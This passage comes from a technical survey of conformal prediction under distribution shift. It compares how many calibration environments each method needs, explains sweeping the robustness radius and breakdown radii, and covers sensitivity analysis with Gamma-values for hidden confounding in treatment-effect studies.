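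At α = 0.1, one-sided scores such as absolute errors need 9 environments for a finite threshold. Dunn and colleagues construct two-sided intervals directly from the outcomes, which requires 19 environments. Another of their methods builds an interval within each environment and then combines the intervals. It needs 39 environments with at least 39 cases each, and its coverage is higher than necessary.

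Using a single case per environment ignores most of the data and makes the result depend on which cases are drawn. Dunn and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and averaging the resulting p-values. This lowers the guaranteed coverage to 1 − 2α, although coverage in practice is close to 1 − α. They also consider averaging the environments' cumulative distributions, which balances coverage and set size well but is valid only asymptotically, as the number of environments grows.

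A later method by Lee and colleagues, which Duchi and colleagues describe, uses all the cases and keeps the full guarantee. It gives each environment a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its scores, and puts the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinite score. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of these weighted scores. With 5 environments, the finite scores have a total weight of 5/6, which is less than 90%, so the 90% threshold is infinite even if each environment has a million cases. With 19 environments, the threshold is the 94.7% quantile of the pooled finite scores, with each environment weighted equally. When Duchi and colleagues chose δ to give the methods comparable coverage, the sets from Lee and colleagues' method were similar in size to their own.

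### Ambiguity sets with a calibrated size

In distributionally robust optimization, an ambiguity set is the collection of distributions against which a decision must hold. The ball in robust conformal prediction is one example. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven*, sets the radius of such a ball by applying conformal prediction across exchangeable tasks or simulated environments. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

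Guo uses one model to predict the centre of the ball and another to predict how far the true distribution will lie from that centre, based on features such as the sample size or market volatility. Guo then corrects the predicted radius using held-out tasks. Given the features, the best radius is the conditional 1 − β quantile of the true distance. If the predicted radius is within Δ of this quantile with probability 1 − a, adding Δ to it gives a ball that contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β − a.

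The rank argument is unchanged, so 95% confidence again requires at least 19 calibration tasks. Measuring the distance exactly requires knowing each task's true distribution, which is realistic mainly in simulation. In experiments on inventory and investment problems, Guo found that calibration can improve reliability but doesn't necessarily give smaller radii or better decisions. He also warns that randomly splitting financial time series would invalidate the guarantee.

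In robotics, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) calibrates a KL radius on individual transitions instead of whole environments. A world model predicts a distribution over the robot's next state in a compressed representation of its camera images. The method computes the KL divergence between this prediction and the distribution inferred from the next image, and conformal calibration turns these divergences into a radius. The robot then plans for the worst predictions within that radius, after a separate check excludes implausible states.

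On a real robot arm, the failure rate in one set of tests fell from 44% to 13%, but this result is for the complete system and doesn't show how much the radius contributed. A robot can record thousands of transitions, which solves the problem of small K, but the guarantee then covers only another transition of the same kind, which excludes those in a kitchen where transitions follow a new distribution.

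*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) considers the opposite extreme, in which every case has its own unknown distribution and supplies only one outcome. For example, patients with identical records may respond differently to a drug because of unrecorded biological factors. No one can measure the distance between two distributions from one draw each, but conformal prediction still gives some information about the next one.

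Let C be a conformal set with a miss rate of at most γ. On average, the next distribution places at most γ of its probability outside C. By Markov's inequality, the share it places there exceeds γ/δ with probability at most δ. The ambiguity set contains all distributions that place at most γ/δ of their probability outside C. Its size depends on the chosen confidence level, not on an estimate of the shift.

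With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% probability that the next distribution places at most 10% of its probability outside the 99% conformal set. Duchi and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee, but their set is finite with 9 environments, while this one needs 99 because it has only one case per environment. Zhang and Zhu combine several values of γ to describe the next distribution in more detail, and show that finding the worst case reduces to a small linear program.

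### Using a nearby source

Protecting against every source can be more conservative than necessary if the new case clearly resembles one of them. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, choose a source separately for each case. Their method adds a little random noise to the new input and picks the source with the largest share of its training inputs near that point, so a source isn't favored just for being large. It then calibrates on that source, giving more weight to cases close to the noisy input. For an elderly patient, it might use a hospital that treats mainly elderly patients, even if most patients at the new hospital are young.

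This method needs neither a radius nor exchangeable environments, and the target inputs don't have to follow a mixture of the source distributions. But it assumes that the same labelling rule applies everywhere, which can't be confirmed from unlabelled data. The target inputs must also occur in at least one source, and coverage is only approximately 1 − α.

### How many environments each guarantee needs

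The table compares the methods for 90% coverage. Environments used to train the model come on top of the numbers given.

| Method | Assumption about the new environment | Guarantee | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest radius from a fixed reference | Exchangeable with the others | Within the radius with probability K/(K + 1) | 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% |
| Zou and Liu | Within ρ of a mixture of sources | 90% coverage | 1, but the user supplies ρ |
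| Duchi and colleagues | Exchangeable with the others | 90% of its cases covered, with probability 1 − δ | 9 for δ = 0.1, 19 for δ = 0.05 |
| Lee and colleagues | Exchangeable with the others | 90% coverage, averaged over environments | 9 |
| Dunn and colleagues, one case each | Exchangeable with the others | 90% coverage, averaged over environments | 9 or 19, depending on the score |
| Guo | Exchangeable tasks | Ball contains the distribution with probability 1 − β | 9 for β = 0.1, 19 for β = 0.05 |
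| Zhang and Zhu | Exchangeable, one case each | At most 10% outside the 99% set, with probability 90% | 99 |
| Hore and colleagues | Same labelling rule, overlapping inputs | Approximately 90% coverage | 1 |

If a user has at least 9 exchangeable environments, calibrating across them is simpler than estimating a radius and gives at least as strong a guarantee. A radius becomes useful when the new environment may differ from the known ones in ways exchangeability doesn't allow. The user can then compute a threshold for each known environment at an inflated level and take the highest, with ρ covering only the new environment's distance from the nearest mixture of the known ones.

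With five hospitals as environments, none of the methods based on exchangeability can give a finite threshold for 90% average coverage. They would need nine hospitals, and more cases from the same five don't help. However, nine labelled cases from the new hospital are enough for ordinary split conformal prediction to give a finite 90% threshold.

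## Sweeping the radius as a sensitivity parameter

A developer with data from five hospitals and no labels from a sixth has little evidence for any one radius. Instead of choosing one, the developer can compute the prediction set for a range of radii, report how the set grows as the radius increases, and state the radius at which it becomes too large to support the conclusion that matters.

### A grid of radii

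The table shows a short sweep for α = 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence. The last two columns give the width of a regression interval relative to the ordinary one, first for normal errors and then for heavy-tailed errors (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Radius ρ | Inflated level | Cut among 1,000 scores | Width, normal errors | Width, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
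| 0 | 0.900 | 901st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.949 | 951st | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.973 | 974th | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 993rd | 1.60 | 2.63 |

The levels are the same for every model and dataset, so the widths are the informative part of a sweep. A radius of 1 makes the heavy-tailed intervals more than 2.5 times as wide.

The number of calibration scores determines the largest radius in the grid. With 1,000 scores, the level can't exceed about 0.999, so the largest usable radius is about 9.8 for chi-squared, 0.37 for KL and just under 0.1 for total variation. The grid should be finest near zero, because half of the level's rise from 0.900 to 0.999 happens before the chi-squared radius reaches about 0.05.

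### From the grid to a breakdown radius

People usually want a prediction set in order to conclude something from it, for instance that a patient doesn't have a certain disease or that a robot won't hit a wall. The breakdown radius is the smallest ρ at which the set no longer supports that conclusion. One can find it without a grid:

1. Find the lowest score of any label that contradicts the conclusion.
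2. Find the share β of the calibration distribution below that score.
3. If β is at most 1 − α, the ordinary set already fails to support the conclusion, and the breakdown radius is zero. Otherwise put β into the formula for the required radius, which for chi-squared is (β − (1 − α))²/(β(1 − β)).

Suppose a model predicts that a robot will pass 20 cm from a wall, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The interval excludes a collision as long as its half-width is below 20 cm. About 95.45% of calibration errors are smaller than 20 cm, so at α = 0.1 the breakdown radius is 0.068 in chi-squared, 0.026 in KL and 0.054 in total variation. All three correspond to the same shift, in which errors above 20 cm become 2.2 times as common and make up 10% of cases. In classification, the breakdown radius of a one-label set is the radius at which a second label enters the set.

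The breakdown radius differs from case to case, and would be much larger for a pass at a distance of 30 cm. The estimate is also noisy, because only about 45 of the 1,000 calibration errors in the example exceed 20 cm. Sampling variation in that count moves the estimate between roughly 0.03 and 0.14 in 95% of samples. Breakdown radii from samples of different sizes are hard to compare, because with 100 calibration scores the radius cannot exceed 0.83, however clear the case.

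### What a sweep certifies

Each row of the table has its own conditional guarantee. If the true divergence ρ* is at most 0.05, the set in the second row covers at least 90% of target cases, and if ρ* is at most 0.2, the set in the third row does too. These guarantees hold for radii fixed in advance. The sweep provides no evidence about which condition is true, because every row uses the same calibration scores.

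A user who keeps the largest radius whose sets look acceptable therefore loses the guarantee. That choice depends on the calibration scores and on the set size the user can tolerate, neither of which is related to ρ*. Suppose a team had good reasons to expect a divergence of up to 0.05, found the sets too wide and switched to 0.02. The level drops from 0.949 to 0.935, and coverage at a true divergence of 0.05 can fall to 88.0%, although the team still claims 90%.

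Reading off a breakdown radius is safer than choosing a radius in this way. The sets are nested, so the set for a given radius contains the sets for all smaller radii. If a case's breakdown radius exceeds ρ* but the conclusion is false, then the set for ρ* has missed the true label, which happens with probability at most α. A user can therefore inspect the whole grid without correcting for the number of radii in it. The guarantee applies to a case drawn at random from the target, not to one chosen for its large breakdown radius.

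### A grid marked by measured coverage

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues swept the two-part radius described earlier, which limits how far every score may move (the local part) and what share of cases may move anywhere (the global part). They calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on 49,000 others that had been artificially corrupted with noise, motion blur or fog at five severities. They wanted coverage of at least 90% in at least 90% of calibration samples, which is stricter than requiring 90% coverage on average.

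For the second severity, a grid plots the local part on one axis and the global part on the other. The colour of each point gives the median number of labels per set, and a curve marks where the measured success rate reaches 90%. The sets grow steeply with the local part and only gently with the global part, so on this task the global part gives protection with the smallest increase in set size.

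The curve is computed from the true labels of the corrupted images, so a user facing an unknown shift could not compute it, though they could compute the colours. The curve shows which radii would have been enough for a shift that Long and colleagues had already observed, much as the required radius does when the radius is a single number. Long and colleagues also used measured coverage to choose the pair for their main comparison, a local part of 0.002 and a global part of 0.02. They picked it so that one of their methods reached 90% average coverage at the mildest severity. With that pair, their best method kept its stricter guarantee at the first two severities and lost it as the corruption grew.

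One of the methods also adds the Wasserstein radius of 0.02 mentioned earlier to allow for sampling error in the calibration scores. Certifying such a radius requires a lower bound on the density of the scores, which users rarely know. Long and colleagues point out that the high-probability guarantee for the true distribution doesn't follow from a radius chosen heuristically. Under the mildest motion blur, the method with the 0.02 radius returned all 1,000 labels in 34% of trials.

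Their driving experiment shows why good measured coverage doesn't validate a radius. They calibrated predictions of vehicle positions on cars driving straight and tested them on turning cars. Coverage was 66.9% with no allowance for the shift, and 91.8% when every error was allowed to grow by up to 8 metres. But the 90% quantile of the error was 20.2 metres for straight driving and 29.7 metres for turning, so some errors must have grown by at least 9.5 metres. The assumed limit of 8 metres was therefore false. The intervals still covered enough cases because the finite-sample correction added almost 3 metres. Long and colleagues list estimating the size of the shift, and allowing for the error in that estimate, as an open problem.

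### Hidden confounding as a shift

Researchers in causal inference have used sweeps for much longer, because they often face a shift that no data can measure. For a patient who took a drug, the individual treatment effect is the difference between the patient's outcome with the drug and the outcome without it. The second outcome never happened, so researchers have to predict it from patients who didn't take the drug. Those patients form the calibration distribution, and the patients who took the drug form the target distribution.

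If doctors chose the treatment based only on recorded characteristics x, reweighting the calibration cases would correct the shift completely. But doctors may also have reacted to something the records leave out, such as how ill the patient looked. Such a hidden confounder changes the relationship between x and the outcome, and we can't determine by how much from any amount of data on treated and untreated patients.

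Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, limit this shift with a parameter Γ ≥ 1. Let u be the hidden confounder. The marginal sensitivity model, which they take from earlier work, assumes that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given x and u)/(odds of treatment given x) ≤ Γ

Suppose half the patients with certain characteristics receive the drug, so the odds of treatment are 1. With Γ = 2, knowing the hidden factor could move the odds to anywhere between 1/2 and 2, and the probability to between 1/3 and 2/3. With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

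Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on the shift. Among patients with the same x, an outcome must be between 1/Γ and Γ times as common in one treatment group as in the other. In *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) reach the same limits without assuming a separate hidden variable. They compare the odds of treatment given x with the odds given x and the potential outcome.

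In the simplest case everyone has the same probability of treatment, and the ratio between the target and calibration distributions lies between 1/Γ and Γ. The missed cases can then become at most Γ times as common, so it is enough to leave a share α/Γ of the calibration distribution above the cut. The level is

1 − α/Γ

which is 0.95 for Γ = 2 and α = 0.1. In the worst case the hardest third of the cases becomes twice as common and the other two thirds half as common.

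Jin, Ren and Candès give two procedures. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") procedure uses this level plus a margin for sampling error, and guarantees coverage with a chosen confidence over calibration samples. The marginal procedure guarantees average coverage without this margin, but its weighting is more conservative. It gives every covered case the lowest allowed weight and every missed case the highest, then divides by the total. A true ratio would average to 1, but with Γ = 2 these weights don't, and the level rises to 0.973. The table gives the large-sample levels for the simplest case at α = 0.1.

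| Γ | PAC procedure | Marginal procedure | Chi-squared radius with the same level as PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.327 |

With 1,000 scores, the marginal procedure returns an infinite interval once Γ exceeds about 10.5.

### A limit on every ratio or on the average

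The Γ model limits the ratio for every case, while a divergence or Ai and Ren's conditional radius limits an average. Either kind of limit can be tighter. With Γ = 2, the chi-squared divergence can be as large as 0.5, and a chi-squared ball of that radius would need a level of 0.985 instead of 0.95. Jin, Ren and Candès add that their limits can depend on x, so a large but known difference in patients' characteristics doesn't count toward the allowance for hidden confounding.

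The comparison reverses when confounding is strong for a few people. Suppose a hidden factor makes 0.2% of outcomes 20 times as common and hardly changes the rest. The Γ model needs Γ = 20 and a level of 0.995. The KL divergence is only about 0.083, which needs a level of 0.980, and the total variation distance is 0.038, which needs 0.938. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) and *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) both criticize the Γ model because a large Γ can make the range of possible effects too wide to be informative. The second paper replaces the maximum ratio with an f-divergence, which gives the same kind of ball used in robust conformal prediction.

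### The Γ-value

The Γ-value is a breakdown radius for one person's treatment effect. To test whether a treated person benefited, Jin, Ren and Candès compute a one-sided interval for the effect at each Γ. The Γ-value is the smallest Γ at which the interval includes zero.

Suppose untreated outcomes are normally distributed around the model's prediction with a standard deviation of 1, and a treated person's outcome is 1.9 above the prediction. About 2.9% of untreated people would have an outcome at least that high. In the simplest case, the PAC level gives a Γ-value of 0.1/0.029, or about 3.5, so a hidden variable would have to change the odds of treatment by a factor of about 3.5 to explain the result away. The marginal procedure gives about 1.9 for the same person. Because the Γ-value depends on the procedure, a report that quotes one should also name the procedure used.

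The error control uses the nesting argument given earlier. Let Γ* be the true strength of confounding. If the effect is actually zero or negative but the Γ-value exceeds Γ*, the interval at Γ* must have missed the true effect, which happens with probability at most α. This bound assumes that the analyst knows the probability of treatment given x. If that probability is estimated, estimation error lowers the guarantee, though the loss was close to zero in most of their simulations. Barring an error, a large Γ-value therefore means that either the person benefited or the confounding is at least that strong, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) also notes.

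### Γ-values for a mindset intervention

Jin, Ren and Candès applied both procedures to a study of students' academic performance in which some had received a mindset intervention. They used about 4,650 untreated students for calibration and tested about 2,250 treated ones, with α = 0.1, averaging over ten random splits. The first two percentage columns show the share of treated students counted as having benefited at each Γ. For comparison, the last two show the calculated share that would count if the intervention had no effect on anyone, there were no hidden confounding and everyone had the same probability of treatment.

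| Γ | Marginal procedure | PAC procedure | No effect, marginal | No effect, PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.60% | 20.46% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.80% | 9.65% | 2.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.54% | 6.95% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

The opposite test, for harm, flagged 3.58% of students at Γ = 1 and about 1% or fewer at Γ = 2. As a group, the students therefore did better than expected from the calibration data, even allowing for some confounding.

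The evidence about individual students is weaker. Some had Γ-values as high as 25 under the PAC procedure, which Jin, Ren and Candès describe as robust evidence of a positive effect. But even with no effect and no confounding, up to about 0.4% of students (nine out of 2,250) would exceed 25 by chance, because some students do unusually well.

The guarantee limits mistakes to 10% of all treated students, not 10% of those with high Γ-values. At Γ = 2, fewer than 10% of the students counted as having benefited, so all of them could be mistakes without violating the guarantee. Jin, Ren and Candès leave conclusions about selected groups to a companion paper. In their simulations with random effects, they found no mistakes among the people selected. In their main example, though, the same hidden variable raises both the outcome and the effect, which makes such mistakes nearly impossible.

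### Comparing a breakdown radius with known shifts

A breakdown radius of 0.068 or a Γ-value of 3.5 becomes useful once one can judge whether a shift of that size is likely. Jin, Ren and Candès recall an early example from 1959, when researchers argued over whether smoking causes lung cancer or some hormone causes both. Cornfield and his co-authors calculated how strongly such a hormone would have to be associated with smoking to explain the data, and concluded that no such factor could reasonably exist. They could draw on medical knowledge of what hormones do, but most users have to look for a benchmark in their own data.

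One benchmark is the divergence between past periods or between sites. If the conclusion breaks down at 0.068 and the required radius from one year to the next has never exceeded 0.02, another ordinary year is unlikely to overturn it. The benchmark has to measure the same thing as the breakdown radius. In the earlier example with two sensors, the shift had a chi-squared divergence of 0.444 on the full data and 0.069 on the scores, but the required radius was 0.048. A conclusion with a breakdown radius of 0.068 would therefore survive that shift, even though 0.068 is far below the full-data divergence. Sampling noise also inflates estimated divergences. With ten bins and 200 labelled cases from each year, the estimated chi-squared divergence between two years averages about 0.09 even if nothing changes.

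Another benchmark comes from hiding a covariate that the data do contain:

1. Estimate each person's odds of treatment from all recorded characteristics.
2. Estimate them again without one characteristic, such as age.
3. Divide the first odds by the second. If the result is below 1, take its reciprocal.

If someone's probability of treatment is 55% with age and 40% without it, the odds ratio is about 1.8. A Γ of 3.5 then means that the hidden factor would have to be considerably stronger than age is for this person. Yin and colleagues also provide tools for calibrating Γ from observed data. The same idea works for prediction sets when the target inputs and some past target labels are available. We can reweight the calibration cases on all inputs but one and compute the radius still required. In the two-sensor example, leaving out the sensor's identity gives a radius of 0.048.

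These benchmarks can mislead. Hiding age changes little if the records still show whether someone has retired, so the ratio understates how much age matters. Hidden factors can also act together, so two with a ratio of 1.8 each could combine to about 3.4. The model requires the limit to hold for everyone, so the relevant number is the largest ratio, which often comes from a few people whose odds are poorly estimated.

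A benchmark can also be too high. If a clinic gives the drug mostly on Mondays, hiding the weekday produces a large ratio, even though the weekday may be unrelated to patients' health. Yin and colleagues use a version of the model that avoids this problem because it measures how the odds vary with the outcome.

The main weakness is that the unknown shift need not be similar in size to the known ones. Researchers often record the characteristics they consider most important, which would make the unrecorded ones weaker, but they also leave out whatever is hard to measure, such as how ill a patient looks. Data from past years can't show the effect of a change that has never happened before, such as a new definition of the disease. It helps to choose the benchmark before computing the breakdown radius, because otherwise the user can keep looking until they find a past shift smaller than that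 radius.

Jin, Ren and Candès suggest that future work could check Γ more directly, using a small randomized experiment to help test or calibrate it. It already follows from their theory that if we know the treatment can't improve a certain outcome for anyone, then at α = 0.1 the Γ-value of a randomly chosen person is a 90% lower confidence bound for Γ*.

### Other measures of the smallest harmful shift

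The same approach works for quantities other than prediction sets. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, estimate the worst average loss that a fixed model could have under shifts of increasing size. Their radius limits how much more common any case may become. If no case may become more than twice as common, the worst target is the half of the population with the highest expected loss. Sweeping the radius then shows how small a subgroup has to be before the model's performance on it can become unacceptable.

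If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, a set that covers 95% of the calibration distribution still covers at least 90% of any half of it. Γ = 2 required the same 95% level, because in both cases the miss rate can at most double.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also let the user choose which part of the distribution may change. For a model that diagnoses a disease, the user might let doctors' blood test orders change while the patients stay the same. In their example, the worst-case shift changed the patients' ages substantially when all the inputs could change, but very little when only test orders could. A breakdown radius for a specific change is easier to judge than one for an arbitrary shift, since a hospital may know how its testing policy differs from others. But the method only reweights existing cases, so data from an emergency department can't show how the model would perform in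 intensive care, where different events occur.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value applies the idea to a statistical estimate. It equals exp(−d), where d is the smallest KL divergence at which the estimate would change sign. A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough to change the sign. For a normally distributed quantity whose mean is half a standard deviation above zero, d is 0.125 and the s-value is about 0.88.
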